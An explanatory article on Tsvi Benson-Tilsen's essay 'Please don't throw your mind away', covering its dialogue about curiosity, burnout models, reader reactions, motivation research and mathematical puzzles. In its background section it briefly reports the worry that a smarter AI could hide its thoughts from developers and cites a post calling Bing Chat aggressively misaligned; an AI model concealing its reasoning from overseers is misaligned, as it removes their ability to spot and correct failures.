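# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay "Please don't throw your mind away" on curiosity in research

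## The essay, its author and its readers

In *Please don't throw your mind away* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asks people working on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially newcomers, not to suppress their curiosity just because the problem is urgent. He argues that thinking about things out of interest is a central way a mind grows, so people who stop doing it for the sake of the cause make their own lives worse and lose understanding that the cause may need.

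Benson-Tilsen posted the essay on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 February 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, started LessWrong in 2009 as a place to discuss how to reason better, and AI has since become one of its main subjects. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some give money to fight malaria or campaign for farm animals. Others have concluded that keeping humanity from destroying itself matters most. Many of this second group also read LessWrong, and Benson-Tilsen wrote the essay for them.

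### The danger and the hurry

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, and nothing obvious would stop such systems from going well past the human level. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Developers can usually see and repair failures in a system weaker than they are, but they may not get the chance with a cleverer one because, as Benson-Tilsen told Mother Jones (2026), "you cannot tell what it's thinking, because it could hide its thoughts". Many people in both communities therefore consider badly aligned AGI an existential risk, one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future.

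If the danger comes with AGI, the time left to prepare is the time until AGI, and people in the field constantly argue about their "timelines", or estimates of how long that will be. A LessWrong moderator recalled that a decade before the essay it was easy to expect another thirty to sixty years. Then OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. On the day Benson-Tilsen's essay appeared, another LessWrong user published a post about Microsoft's new chatbot titled "Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned". Three months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

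Someone who arrived in those months with a sense of duty could easily conclude that they should spend every spare hour on the problem. Some people felt the urgency themselves, while others, in Benson-Tilsen's account, picked it up from the people around them or merely had the impression that everyone thought everyone ought to feel it.

### The author

Benson-Tilsen is a mathematician. According to *Our Team*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he earned a degree in mathematics at the University of Chicago, went on leave from a doctoral programme in logic at Berkeley, and joined MIRI in June 2017. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, a nonprofit whose researchers were by then working on the alignment of advanced AI. Benson-Tilsen worked there on the theory of rational agents. He studied logical uncertainty, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that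 nobody has yet proved or refuted. He had collaborated on "Logical Induction" (2016), which gives a general method for doing so. He also looked for ways of making decisions that an agent would not want to change after reflecting on them.

By 2023 much of his writing concerned what happens inside a mind as it comes to understand something new. On his blog, tsvibt (2023), "The voyage of novelty" starts from the reason people want AGI, which is for it to understand things nobody has understood yet. He adds that nobody knows how such new understanding relates to control within a mind. "Wildfire of strategicness" concerns a mind that makes many goals achievable without pushing the world towards any of them. If some part of that mind began to act strategically, it could recruit the rest, as a spark sets fire to a dry prairie. On LessWrong, where he writes as TsviBT, he has complained that the alignment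 field never grasped that a highly capable mind has a source of new knowledge, and that this source involves deep change. An essay about human curiosity was therefore close to his work on AI. He also blogged that year about a subject unrelated to AI, how "apology" came to mean nearly the opposite of the Greek word it comes from.

He left MIRI, where he worked on AGI alignment, after seven years. Mother Jones reports that he had decided neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which he runs with Rachel Reid. It promotes germline engineering, the alteration of DNA that children inherit and pass on. In his 2025 funding appeal on Manifund, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, he says his ultimate aim is to reduce existential risk. He argues that alignment is probably too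 hard for people now alive, so the world needs to delay AGI and raise a generation with more very intelligent people in it. He thinks germline engineering is the only method likely both to work and to be feasible soon.

The plan faces serious obstacles. According to Mother Jones, every developed country prohibits or tightly restricts editing embryos for reproduction, and altering a complex trait would require changes at dozens to thousands of places in the genome, with effects that scientists understand poorly. The plan would also take decades, because the children have to grow up. Benson-Tilsen concedes a substantial probability that AGI will come too soon for them to help. The magazine gives his odds as around 20 percent by 2050, but its wording leaves unclear whether the figure refers to the arrival of AGI or to AGI turning on people.

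The appeal is useful to a reader of the essay mainly for its form. It is a pure case of backward chaining, which means choosing what to do by reasoning back from a goal to the steps it requires. Benson-Tilsen's complaint is that people let this way of working crowd out other things. He has never objected to the method itself, and he says in the essay that it can be good.

### The essay in four parts

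About half of the text is a dialogue between "Tsvi" and "Arrival", which Benson-Tilsen presents as the kind of conversation he often has with people who are new to the field. Arrival wants to work on machine learning because people seem to think current methods may be close to reaching AGI, so it would be sensible to know how they work. Arrival also sees a fair chance of learning enough to help on somebody's project. Tsvi finds this reasonable, though he doubts that AGI is very near. He then asks whether anything has struck Arrival as fun lately.

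Arrival has seen a video of an octopus doing "a really weird swirly thing" and gets out a phone to show it. Tsvi wonders whether the animal is cleaning itself, as a cat does, though it hardly seems to touch itself. Arrival suggests that the movement may be a display, perhaps a mating dance or a way to frighten predators by looking like a large, coordinated force. Early humans might have scared off predators by singing and dancing in unison. Tsvi objects that a single octopus isn't as large as a spread-out group of people. Arrival mentions being "really into animal behavior", but hasn't thought about it recently because of machine learning.

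Tsvi worries when he sees a small curiosity giving way to a plan, and he fears that Arrival will think the community is asking for that. Arrival is unconvinced and says twice that nobody has told them to stop thinking about anything. Tsvi grants that most people in the field might agree with him if asked, but he thinks people send the message through what they pay attention to. A person may advise a newcomer to keep plenty of time for other pursuits, and then become excited only when the newcomer describes a plan to prevent disaster. Newcomers who have come to be told what to learn notice this quickly, and some would imagine such a message even if nobody sent it.

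The dialogue is weak evidence. Benson-Tilsen wrote both parts, and he claims only that the pattern "seems common to me around here", without counting how many newcomers fit it. But the dialogue does show well how few signs of the pattern are visible from outside. Arrival is polite, diligent and in no distress, and has a sound reason for every choice. In the rest of the conversation, Tsvi distinguishes playful thinking, which doesn't have to be justified by its usefulness, from real and fake urgent thinking. He also answers Arrival's suspicion that all this is a recipe for goofing off.

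In a synopsis after the dialogue, Benson-Tilsen asks readers not to throw their minds away and not to tell others to. He also asks them not to hint, through oblique remarks or body language, that someone has wasted energy on something whose benefit they cannot see. He admits that this creates a conflict, because a community that wants to coordinate against existential risk has to discourage some uses of time. He asks "How to deal with this conflict?" and leaves the question open. He ends the synopsis by advising anyone who has forgotten how to play to take a long walk without electronics or managerial duties, stare at objects with no particular goal, and keep staring if one of them turns out to be odd or beautiful.

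Benson-Tilsen then lists eighteen reasons, most of them a sentence or two long, under the heading "Highly theoretical justifications for having fun". The first, which he calls the obvious and central thing, is that throwing your mind away makes your life worse. The others concern learning, motivation, forming new ideas and independence from the crowd. He cites no studies for any of them.

The last part is an appendix of eight puzzles that had caught the author's eye, none of them about AI. At four in the morning, in heavy rain, he notices a wave in a gutter that bends the opposite way from all the other wakes, and he puts a waterproofed foot into the stream to see what changes. In another puzzle, he finds a mandala lying on the grass beside a street in Oakland. Its outer petals repeat 16 times around the circle and its inner petals 8 times, while other rings repeat 28, 24, 32 and 12 times.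 Four is the largest number that divides all of these, so the smallest turn that leaves the whole figure looking the same is a quarter turn. Mathematicians describe symmetries using objects called groups, and he asks whether any collection of groups has a unique greatest common subgroup, in the way that whole numbers have a greatest common divisor, and whether one could always draw a mandala to match. Like most of the puzzles, this one ends with an unanswered question. In the shortest, he asks why wet patches on walls are sometimes shaped like a V and sometimes like an A.

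### Strohl's model of burnout

Early in the dialogue, Tsvi asks whether Arrival has read Logan Strohl's *My Model Of EA Burnout* (2023), which had appeared on LessWrong the month before. The essay relies on that post for its account of how urgency does harm.

Strohl treats values as drives that make a person choose one course of action over another. Writing in the first person, Strohl imagines someone with eleven "True Values", including novelty, beauty, growth, comfort, excitement and the wellbeing of others. This person learns that a nuclear war, a pandemic or AI might kill everyone, and becomes more frightened than before. Fear narrows their attention to two of the eleven values, the wellbeing of others and their own survival. The other values then drop out because of the argument that none of them can be had if everybody is dead. So the person adopts a new strategy and, under the influence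 of new friends who think the same way, a new list of "Should Values", headed by impact.

In Strohl's example, the person gives up game design. Making computer games takes a great deal of time and doesn't save the world, so by the new list it doesn't matter. By the old list it was valuable because it offered novelty, beauty, growth and excitement. Some of the new values resemble old ones (impact is something like power, collaboration something like social harmony), but a person can see that collaboration is useful without being moved by it. Over a couple of years, career, friends and hobbies all come to serve the new list, and the drives that used to get this person out of bed go almost entirely unsatisfied. Gradually the person becomes unable to act at all, even when alone and free to do anything, panics at the thought of work, and is exhausted all the time.

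Strohl, who reports having largely recovered from severe burnout, thinks recovery takes years. Strohl advises always acting from one's true values, treating other values as instruments, and giving the cause what is left over from a life that is going well. Strohl bases the model on introspection and on knowing other effective altruists, calls it incomplete, and expects that burnout has other causes too.

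Benson-Tilsen adds that hard thinking is especially prone to this swap because it helps with almost any goal, so anyone who adopts a cause soon feels obliged to do it. Thinking hard out of duty then displaces the hard thinking that used to grow out of play. Arrival's octopus plays the same role as the computer games. But Strohl's model predicts exhaustion, which people notice and report, and Arrival isn't tired. If Benson-Tilsen is right, a person can lose a good deal without any symptom, which is a larger claim than Strohl's and harder to check.

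### Reception

The essay was very popular on LessWrong, where it has 393 points and 49 comments, compared with 62 points and two comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. These totals change as people vote and comment. The gap may exist only because Benson-Tilsen was already better known on LessWrong.

The moderator who chose the essay for LessWrong's front page called it timely. The moderator wrote that when AGI had seemed decades off, AI risk was a side interest for many people and left time for play. Now that it was a full-time occupation for so many, "we're almost colluding in creating a culture that doesn't allow time for play". The moderator also missed the posts that people used to write for LessWrong out of plain interest, such as one arguing that there is no such thing as a tree.

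Each year the site's users also vote on which past posts have lasting value. The essay placed seventh in LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025), which lists it as number 6 because it counts from zero. Users had written 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662 of them, and 408 people voted. "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" placed directly above the essay, and Strohl's post came 58th.

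These votes show what readers valued, not whether play helps research in the way Benson-Tilsen says it does. They also came mostly from people who were no longer new. The site multiplied each vote by a measure of the voter's standing, so most long-term users' votes counted eight or nine times and a few counted as many as fourteen, while the newcomers for whom Benson-Tilsen wrote had the least influence. The comments are better evidence of how the essay affected people, though presumably only those with something to report wrote one. One reader had since spent more time on mathematics unrelated to their work. Another had strongly disliked the essay at first, but returned to it a year or two later and found that it described something they had lost and were trying to relearn.

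## Playful thinking and urgent thinking

Tsvi explains that duty can push out the hard thinking that grows from play. Arrival takes him to mean that there is a true kind of thinking and a "should" kind, and that people do the worse one. Tsvi disagrees, because someone who thinks out of duty may be thinking well. He settles on three kinds: urgent fake thinking, urgent real thinking and playful thinking.

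### The three kinds

In urgent fake thinking, as Tsvi describes it, a person appears to be thinking but does little to take in and connect information, notice contradictions, work out what their beliefs imply, look for new hypotheses and concepts, make predictions that could fail, or reduce ideas to their essentials. His example is someone who answers rehearsed questions with arguments from a blog post.

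In urgent real thinking, a person starts with how they want the world to go and tries to work out how to make that happen. They might chain backward from the goal, or chain forward from what they can do now to see where it leads. Urgent thinking can be very abstract. If someone decides their goal requires a piece of scientific understanding and then does the science, Tsvi counts all of it as urgent, because they can see at each step how it should help.

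Playful thinking needs no such link to a goal. Tsvi admits that he can't properly define it and knows it only as something he encounters. His closest description is of thoughts that "exuberantly play themselves out" in their own time, and he suggests that this probably led Arrival to guess at what the octopus was doing. Playful thinking therefore differs from urgent real thinking in why a person thinks about something, though the subject can be the same. Two people may study the same theorem, one because alignment seems to need it and the other because it's lovely.

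Tsvi claims that urgency tends to produce fake thinking, and that even real thinking done out of urgency tends to squash playful thinking. He says these two effects are connected but doesn't explain how. Perhaps someone who considers only ideas with a visible use soon runs short of odd questions and new hypotheses, and their thinking gets closer to repeating what they already know.

Benson-Tilsen says that rehearsing blog-post arguments "usually" isn't thinking. He needs the qualification because someone repeating a familiar argument for AI risk, even word for word, has begun to think if they notice that one step doesn't follow.

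Doodling beside a textbook is harder to classify. Tsvi tells Arrival not to let "the overwhelming urgency of reading the next page" stop the noodling or doodling. A doodle needs no justification, so it belongs with play, but a person can doodle for an hour without forming a hypothesis, and the essay has no term for play that leads to no discoveries. Arrival raises the same worry about goofing off. Tsvi answers that he has nothing against going deep or going fast, and asks only that people leave room for other thinking, which doesn't tell Arrival how to distinguish play from goofing off. Benson-Tilsen thinks that being drawn into something a little tends to lead to being drawn in further, and he told one commenter that "depth is important". If so, it may become clear only later whether someone was playing or goofing off.

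Two cases in the comments also show how much he is asking for. If someone gives up a two-year surfing holiday because alignment is too urgent, he might worry a bit about how they feel about giving it up, but he thinks the decision is sane. If someone stops thinking about things they are really curious about because they can't see how it helps alignment, he wants to know who told them that was a good idea. But surfing is not the sort of thinking he wants to protect, and the holiday would take two years, while a question may take only an evening. It remains unclear what he would tell someone who wanted to spend two years thinking about octopuses, a case where playful thinking would really compete with alignment work.

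Arrival asks whether Tsvi is simply telling people to follow their passion instead of working towards a goal. Tsvi says no, since someone can keep their goal and their project and still let their mind wander now and then. His idea is also not quite the same as "nerdsniping", in which a puzzle that somebody else has crafted catches a person's attention. He thinks nerdsniping can be good, but often finds such puzzles too cute or clever. He prefers things with what he calls eternity, such as Euclidean space, the invention of words or the development of an embryo, which draw people in even though nobody polished them to do so.

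### The box that nobody can carry for two miles

One puzzle in the appendix, "Groups, but without closure", is an example of playful thinking. A group, as Benson-Tilsen describes it, is a set of transformations. One of them does nothing (the identity), each has an inverse that undoes it, and doing one after another always gives a transformation in the set, a property called closure. He first tries removing the identity and finds that mathematicians already have a name for what remains. Closure looks harder to remove, because if you do one transformation and then another, you have surely done some transformation. Then he imagines moving a heavy box a mile northwest, which leaves him too tired to do the same move again.

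In a simple example of such an "almost group", the box moves along a straight line, and each move is a number of miles from −1 to 1. Two moves are combined by adding their numbers, which is allowed only if the total is also from −1 to 1. (Real tiredness would be more restrictive, since carrying the box a mile out and a mile back is two miles of work, but the total is 0.) The identity is 0, and the inverse of any move x is −x. But 1 can't be followed by 1, because the total would be 2, which isn't an allowed move.

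It now matters how you group the moves. Take −1, then 1, then 1. Combining the first pair first gives (−1 + 1) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1, and the rule permits every step. Starting with the last pair, −1 + (1 + 1), fails because 1 + 1 has no value. In a group, both ways always work and agree, so people can leave out the brackets. With the box, the two ways never disagree, since this is still ordinary addition, but one can have a value when the other has none. This is one answer to Benson-Tilsen's question about what interesting things can happen in an almost group that can't happen in a group.

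Mathematicians study something very similar called local groups. Breuillard, Green and Tao (2011), in *The structure of approximate groups*, give a smaller example of the same problem. If the only elements are −1, 0 and 1, then 1 + (−1) + (−1) + 1 has no proper value, because the middle pair has none. They also mention local groups in which two ways of bracketing four elements give different answers, which can't happen with the box. Their definition requires that if you can combine two elements, you can also combine any two that are close enough to them. Moves of at most a mile fail this requirement, because half a mile followed by half a mile just reaches the limit, and lengthening either by an inch exceeds it. Moves of strictly less than a mile meet the requirement, because there is always a little room left.

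Benson-Tilsen ends the puzzle by pointing to approximate groups, the main subject of the same paper. In an approximate group, sums that fall outside the set still exist, and the question is how far outside they fall. Without the one-mile limit on totals, sums of two box moves fill the interval [−2, 2]. Shifting one copy of [−1, 1] a mile back and another a mile forward gives [−2, 0] and [0, 2], which together cover that interval. A set with an identity and inverses is a K-approximate group if K shifted copies of it cover every combination of two members, so the box moves form a 2-approximate group. Breuillard and colleagues mostly consider finite sets, such as the whole numbers from −N to N, where K is again 2. For a finite set, K = 1 means the set is a true group.

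He also asks whether almost groups have a nice classification, and the paper proves a rough one for approximate groups. Any finite K-approximate group inside an ordinary group fits into a limited number of shifted copies of some subgroup, and the limit depends only on K. Apart from a finite piece, this subgroup is nilpotent, which means roughly that the order in which you combine its members matters only in a limited way. The proof doesn't give a figure for the limit.

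Playful thinking doesn't need a use, but it can involve deducing consequences, testing an idea against an example and forming new concepts. Tsvi counts these as real thinking, so play can qualify. He would call the same steps urgent if someone worked through them as training for alignment research.

### How people come to stop

In Benson-Tilsen's account, people come to suppress playful thoughts partly because of social pressure. Newcomers feel this pressure through what excites the people around them, and a habit of deferring to others about what to believe or work on makes them more sensitive to it.

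In a reply to a commenter, he describes how the pressure can also work against people who are suited to urgent work. Alice wants to work intensely, and does. Bob sees her, feels he should do the same, and throws his mind away trying to. He can tell that something is wrong and that it has to do with Alice, so he quietly presses her to ease off. If Bob could openly defend his own need for play, Alice could work as hard as she liked. Benson-Tilsen calls this fairly theoretical, but says it would explain some of his experiences.

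Adam Shimi, who disliked the essay at first and came back to it later, thought it identified the wrong cause. In his comment he guessed that he had been put off by its emphasis on naive deference, which seemed to him an obvious mistake that most people he knew weren't making. He recognised a different problem in himself, "instrumentalization", or the "tyranny of whys". It requires only a goal and a somewhat neurotic investment in it. Other people need not be involved, though it often includes judgements absorbed from them. Whenever a curious or funny idea comes up, the person almost immediately asks whether it is useful for reaching the goal, and nearly every idea fails this test. Shimi found that he trimmed and twisted the few that passed until they seemed to serve the goal, and that in the end all his ideas felt like obligations.

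Benson-Tilsen replied that most of the dialogue is about subordinating everything to a goal, and that it stresses deference only in one late paragraph. Shimi agreed that the point was in the text and said he had been trying to explain why he hadn't been able to get into the essay. Benson-Tilsen also describes a case of his own that fits Shimi's account. When he feels energetic, he tells himself that now is a good time to think hard about alignment, instead of checking what he feels like doing. Another commenter described the same filter, a reflex of asking within seconds of having an idea whether it is "actually impactful".

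These are people's reports about their own minds, so they can't establish which cause is more common. But the cause affects what would help. If newcomers learn to suppress play by seeing whose plans excite people, the people around them can help by taking an interest in playful topics such as octopuses. Someone with Shimi's filter would keep suppressing play even in very relaxed company.

Shimi (2025) also describes how wanting to understand can do damage. In *The True Goal Fallacy*, he traces his first burnout to a promotion to team lead. His job was to choose a goal for the team, but he believed a correct goal already existed and he had to discover it. He questioned his bosses and studied their every word. He would pick a goal one week, find reasons it was obviously wrong, and start again. One boss told him outright that they didn't know the right way forward either, but it took him a year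 and a half to take this in.

He had treated a choice as if it were a question with a hidden answer. *The True Goal Fallacy* recommends picking a decent goal, somewhat arbitrarily, and keeping to it long enough to learn from the results. Shimi's example is Phyllis Buwalda, who worked on the Surveyor Moon landers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Engineers couldn't settle on a design because nobody knew whether the lunar surface was powder, needles or boulders. Buwalda wrote a specification for a surface much like the desert of the American Southwest, hard and grainy with gentle slopes, and the engineers started work.

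This story fits poorly into Benson-Tilsen's scheme. Shimi was taking in information, noticing contradictions and looking for better models, so by Benson-Tilsen's list he was thinking, but he made no progress. Shimi blames his need to understand, a generally good trait that becomes a liability when the goal is vague. That trait is close to the curiosity Benson-Tilsen wants to protect. More play would not have told Shimi which goal to choose, because he needed to stop looking for the answer.

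### Objections to the wording and the examples

Several readers doubted the essay's picture of fun. One found it "awfully convenient" that its examples were all from mathematics and physics, the subjects that impress this audience. Most people, even very technical ones, have fun with sport, drawing or dancing, and the reader feared the examples would imply that smart people ought to enjoy themselves this way. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was writing about playful thinking, not fun in general, and that he had probably caused the confusion by using the word "fun" too loosely. He also denied that physics is obviously more useful for alignment than drawing or dance. The reader then offered two questions of their own: why artists such as John Singer Sargent put so little detail into beautiful faces, and why so many romantic Beatles songs have something sinister in them. Benson-Tilsen thought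 the question about faces might lead to something interesting.

The complaint is fair for the appendix, where all eight puzzles are mathematical or physical. It is less fair for the dialogue, which brings up an octopus, the origin of writing, and the evolution of animals with toxic flesh. But a newcomer who wants to know what counts will probably look at the worked examples, which are the narrowest part of the essay.

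Another objection concerns where this kind of play comes from. Tsvi tells Arrival that it is something "you definitely did when you were a kid", but one reader objected that they hadn't. As a child, this reader rode bikes without wondering how the gears worked, and polished balls of mud without asking why some kinds of mud shone more. They began playing with ideas in their early teens, because books by the physicist Richard Feynman and Yudkowsky's essays described it as what really smart people did. Benson-Tilsen agreed that fun is broader than playful thinking, and in some ways deeper. He added that play can be serious and can involve instruction, even harsh feedback from a mentor, so a person may well learn it from someone else. His answer keeps the concept but allows that play may not always arise on its own. If a teenager takes up curiosity because admired people recommend it, then deferring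 to others can encourage play as well as suppress it.

One commenter called the title hyperbole because a person who does nothing out of curiosity may be limiting their mind but still has one. That is right if the phrase is taken literally, but the synopsis defines it more narrowly as stopping your mind from playing, which a person can do for just an afternoon. Benson-Tilsen seems to have intended the title to be more alarming than this definition, since he calls the phenomenon "perverse" in the comments.

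### Other lines between real and fake

Joe Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher and also writes on AI risk, drew a similar distinction in *Fake thinking and real thinking* (January 2025). He describes five differences that tend to go together in his own mind. When his thinking feels real, he looks past his model of the world to the world itself, uses concepts he actually believes in, does new work instead of replaying old work, cares more about the truth than about defending a position, and feels the subject in his gut. Much of this matches Tsvi's list. Carlsmith's extreme example of fake thinking is the debating he did for a few months in high school. Everyone talked as fast as possible and marked the arguments on a diagram, and an unanswered argument scored regardless of its content.

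Carlsmith has no separate category for play. He treats curiosity as perhaps the clearest sign of real thinking. He also wants to feel the stakes, so for him, thinking for real about an AI catastrophe may bring despair and desperation. Benson-Tilsen expects urgency to make thinking fake. The two views are compatible if the harm comes from a sense of obligation rather than from caring, and Benson-Tilsen does say that intensity is appropriate in the face of existential risk.

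They would still disagree about whether wet patches on walls are worth thinking about. Carlsmith holds that real thinking takes more effort and is worth it roughly in proportion to how important and difficult the topic is. He also advises people to stay aware of why they are thinking about something, and borrows an example from the writer David Chapman in which one person asks whether there is water in the refrigerator and another replies that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. That reply is useless to a thirsty person, though it might be a good starting point for someone thinking playfully.

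Carlsmith is also gentler about the other kind of thinking. He worries that "fake" is too harsh a word, suggests "pretence" instead, and notes that a stored answer is sometimes right. One LessWrong reader of *Fake thinking and real thinking* didn't recognise switching between the two at all, and compared thinking to climbing a hill, in that you always know whether you are doing it. Tsvi's three kinds of thinking also rest on introspection, so they may describe some readers much better than others.

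John Wentworth (2025), in *Fictional Thinking and Real Thinking*, replied that the useful question is which world a thought is about. A spreadsheet of recent crop yields is about the physical world, a Harry Potter novel is mostly about an invented one, and a textbook problem with an infinite plane is about a simple hypothetical one. Someone who explains how a printer should work may be describing a world where things are as they should be. Wentworth calls all but the physical world fictional. He grants that fictional worlds can be very useful, but advises people to notice when they are thinking about one and usually to turn back to the physical world.

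The first objection in the comments on *Fictional Thinking and Real Thinking* came from peterbarnett, who thought the difference between the two was whether someone was actually trying. At twenty, he knew that the animals in factory farms were real and believed that future generations would count factory farming among the worst moral crimes in history, but he kept eating the meat. Wentworth answered that, at a gut level, peterbarnett must have placed the animals in a fictional world, since different parts of a mind can believe different things. If that answer is allowed, it is hard to see what case could count against Wentworth's theory.

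Wentworth's test gives the same result as Tsvi's for rehearsed arguments, since someone who repeats what they have heard may be describing only what people around them say. But it splits play into two kinds. Four of the appendix puzzles are about physical things, such as the hooked wave in the gutter, and four are mathematics, including the box on its ideal line, which Wentworth would have to call fictional. Another commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, objected to this split, using the example of the monster group, an enormous algebraic structure that probably exists only in minds and computers. Andrew Wiles spent years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about whole numbers and so about things one can count. Bagiński argued that Wiles's thinking would have been no less real if he had spent those years on the monster group.

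## What play is said to do for the person thinking

Someone can agree that playful thinking exists and still doubt that they should make time for it. Benson-Tilsen's reasons for the individual to do so reduce to five arguments, some of which rest on premises he doesn't state.

### A worse life

The argument he calls central is that stopping your mind from playing makes your life worse, and that you should be wary of doing things that make your life worse. He finds the first claim obvious, as many readers probably do, so he doesn't defend it. One commenter remembered being curious about nearly everything from age eleven to fourteen, taking online courses in special relativity and songwriting and doing experiments on ants. Then they began to feel that all their learning had to serve a goal, which sapped their motivation. They also mentioned anxiety about knowing less than others and a wish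 for achievements they could talk about, so suppressed play may be only part of the explanation.

The second premise does little to persuade the people Benson-Tilsen most wants to reach, because they already expect to give things up. A doctor in an epidemic knows that long shifts make her life worse, and she may still be right to work them. Benson-Tilsen told a commenter that he brings up alignment because throwing your mind away should look bad even to someone who cares only about alignment, or who thinks they want to sacrifice their wellbeing for it. He needs the other four arguments to persuade that person.

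### Learning not to play

Benson-Tilsen thinks a mind gives up playful thinking if you keep interrupting it, just as a toddler would give up building if you knocked over the blocks whenever the tower was three high. He calls this learned helplessness, the psychologists' term for giving up after finding that nothing you do makes a difference. He says playful thoughts come more readily if you make time for them. This would mean that people can't safely put off play until the emergency is over, because by then they may have forgotten how to play.

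But learned helplessness depends on a lack of control. The toddler has no say in what happens to the blocks, while an adult who decides to finish a chapter before thinking about octopuses knows why and can come back to them later. The loss of curiosity also seems at least partly reversible. The commenter who had experimented on ants was regaining some of their curiosity, though they felt it had been damaged.

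Some indirect evidence comes from experiments on rewards. Typically, researchers give people an interesting task, promise some of them a reward, and later watch who carries on with the task when no reward is available. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. People rewarded just for doing the task later carried on with it less than unrewarded people did, by 0.40 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly two thirds of the unrewarded people did more than the average rewarded person. The drop was 0.36 for rewards that depended on finishing the task and 0.28 for rewards that depended on doing it well. Self-reported interest changed much less, by 0.15 when the reward was for doing the task and 0.17 when it was for finishing it.

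Other psychologists disputed this. Cameron and Pierce had concluded in 1994 that rewards did limited harm to intrinsic motivation and that the harm was easy to prevent in practice. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (1999), in *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, accused critics of confusing whether people control an outcome with whether they experience an action as their own. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) replied in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues* with another meta-analysis.

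A newer analysis mostly supports Deci's side, at least in the laboratory. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, combined 142 randomised experiments and found that rewards overall reduced later free engagement by 0.28 standard deviations. Rewards for finishing a task reduced it by 0.48, while positive feedback increased it by 0.33. The effects on self-reported interest were again weak. Across 42 workplace samples, Lehtivuori found no overall link between rewards and interest in the work.

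None of this tests Benson-Tilsen's claim directly, since nobody interrupted the participants' play and a payment is different from a sense of duty. A 1975 experiment by Ross comes closer. According to *Perceived financial incentive salience and its undermining effect* (Saini, Uppal and Howard, 2025), Ross asked one group to think about the reward during the task and another to think about something else. The first group ended up less interested in the task for its own sake. If a goal such as preventing extinction works like a reward, constantly thinking about it could reduce people's interest even if they never stop themselves from playing.

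Saini and colleagues also followed 169 management students on work placements and 341 employees of a research and development firm. On complex, creative tasks, those who found their pay more noticeable had lower intrinsic motivation, whether or not the pay depended on performance. But the researchers didn't control how noticeable the pay was, so people who were losing interest may have started thinking about money. The result for positive feedback suggests that the people around newcomers can strengthen their interests as well as weaken them.

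### What interest knows

Programmers can often tell that code is ugly before they can say what is wrong with it. Benson-Tilsen thinks taste in ideas works similarly. In his view, interest, fun and a sense of elegance respond to signs that a subject is worth thinking about. You can't list those signs, and the people who advise you don't know them either. So to make use of them, you have to let your mind follow its interest some of the time, "without requiring a legible justification".

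But people also get curious about things that don't matter. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay on fake and real thinking, the reader who compared thinking to climbing a hill admitted to being capable of spending a lot of time figuring out something unimportant. The admission is significant because this reader had an unusually sharp sense of when they were confused and when they were making progress, yet couldn't use it to judge whether a question mattered. Perhaps interest is a good sign that there is something to find, as with wet patches on walls, but a much less reliable sign that anyone needs it.

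The comparison with code has a similar weakness. Programmers develop taste by living with the consequences of bad code, such as bugs and programs they can no longer understand. A newcomer to alignment has had almost no feedback of this kind. The newcomer's advisers know more about which approaches have failed, but they haven't seen anyone align an AGI either. That is a reason to doubt their sense of what is worth thinking about, though it doesn't make the newcomer's sense reliable.

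Benson-Tilsen allows for taste to improve. He says that your thoughts about alignment can inform what you play with, as long as they don't have to justify it. One commenter on his essay decided to dedicate their life to alignment after learning about GPT-3, then spent about six months following whatever was fun. They credit that play with most of what makes them useful as an alignment researcher. But they already cared about the problem, which probably affected what they found fun, so the story is better evidence for playing with questions near alignment than for thinking about octopuses.

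Another reader reported being curious about useful topics but not useless ones, and preferred this to Benson-Tilsen's proposal. Benson-Tilsen could regard this as well-trained taste, or as a habit of filtering topics so quickly that the reader no longer notices doing it. It is hard to tell which from the reader's description.

### Ideas that come to mind when needed

Tsvi likes to stare at a mathematical object until it reaches "semantic satiation", the state in which a repeated word starts to sound like noise. He can then see the object more naively. He changes something about it, looks at it upside down, combines it with something else, or asks why it has to be this way. He thinks he grasps ideas more thoroughly this way than by checking whether he can do the textbook exercises, and that the ideas become more useful to him elsewhere.

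The appendix puzzle "What's a circle?" shows how this might work. On a flat plane, a circle is a closed curve whose points are all the same distance from a centre. It is also a curve that bends equally everywhere, a curve that encloses the most area for its length, and (roughly) a curve that slides along itself when you turn the whole plane. Each of these descriptions implies the others. Benson-Tilsen asks what happens to them on other surfaces.

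A loop drawn straight round an endless pipe bends equally everywhere on the surface, because an ant walking along it never has to turn left or right. Turning the pipe also slides the loop along itself. But no point on the pipe's surface is the same walking distance from every part of the loop, and the loop doesn't enclose a finite area. Someone can do most school exercises about circles knowing only the definition with the centre, but playing with all four definitions shows that they are separate ideas which coincide on flat paper and can differ on other surfaces. A person who has found this out is more likely to recognise one of those ideas in an unfamiliar problem.

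Arrival objects that it seems more important to understand many things fairly well, so as to start combining them and find out where the alignment field stands. Tsvi compares this to writing a program in a hurry, using only the functions you already know and repeating the same clumsy code in several places. The program works for now, but when you come back to it you struggle to see why you wrote it that way, and you have to refactor it (reorganise it without changing what it does). Tsvi likens playing with ideas to finding the right functions and turning repeated code into one general, reusable piece.

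Arrival could also use the comparison to reply that programmers don't refactor everything, and that a script they will run once can stay ugly. Since Arrival doesn't yet know which parts of linear algebra will matter, it could make sense to learn the whole subject quickly and later play with whatever keeps coming up. It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from playfulness. A lecturer could set the loop on the pipe as an exercise, and a student who did it purely out of duty might learn just as much.

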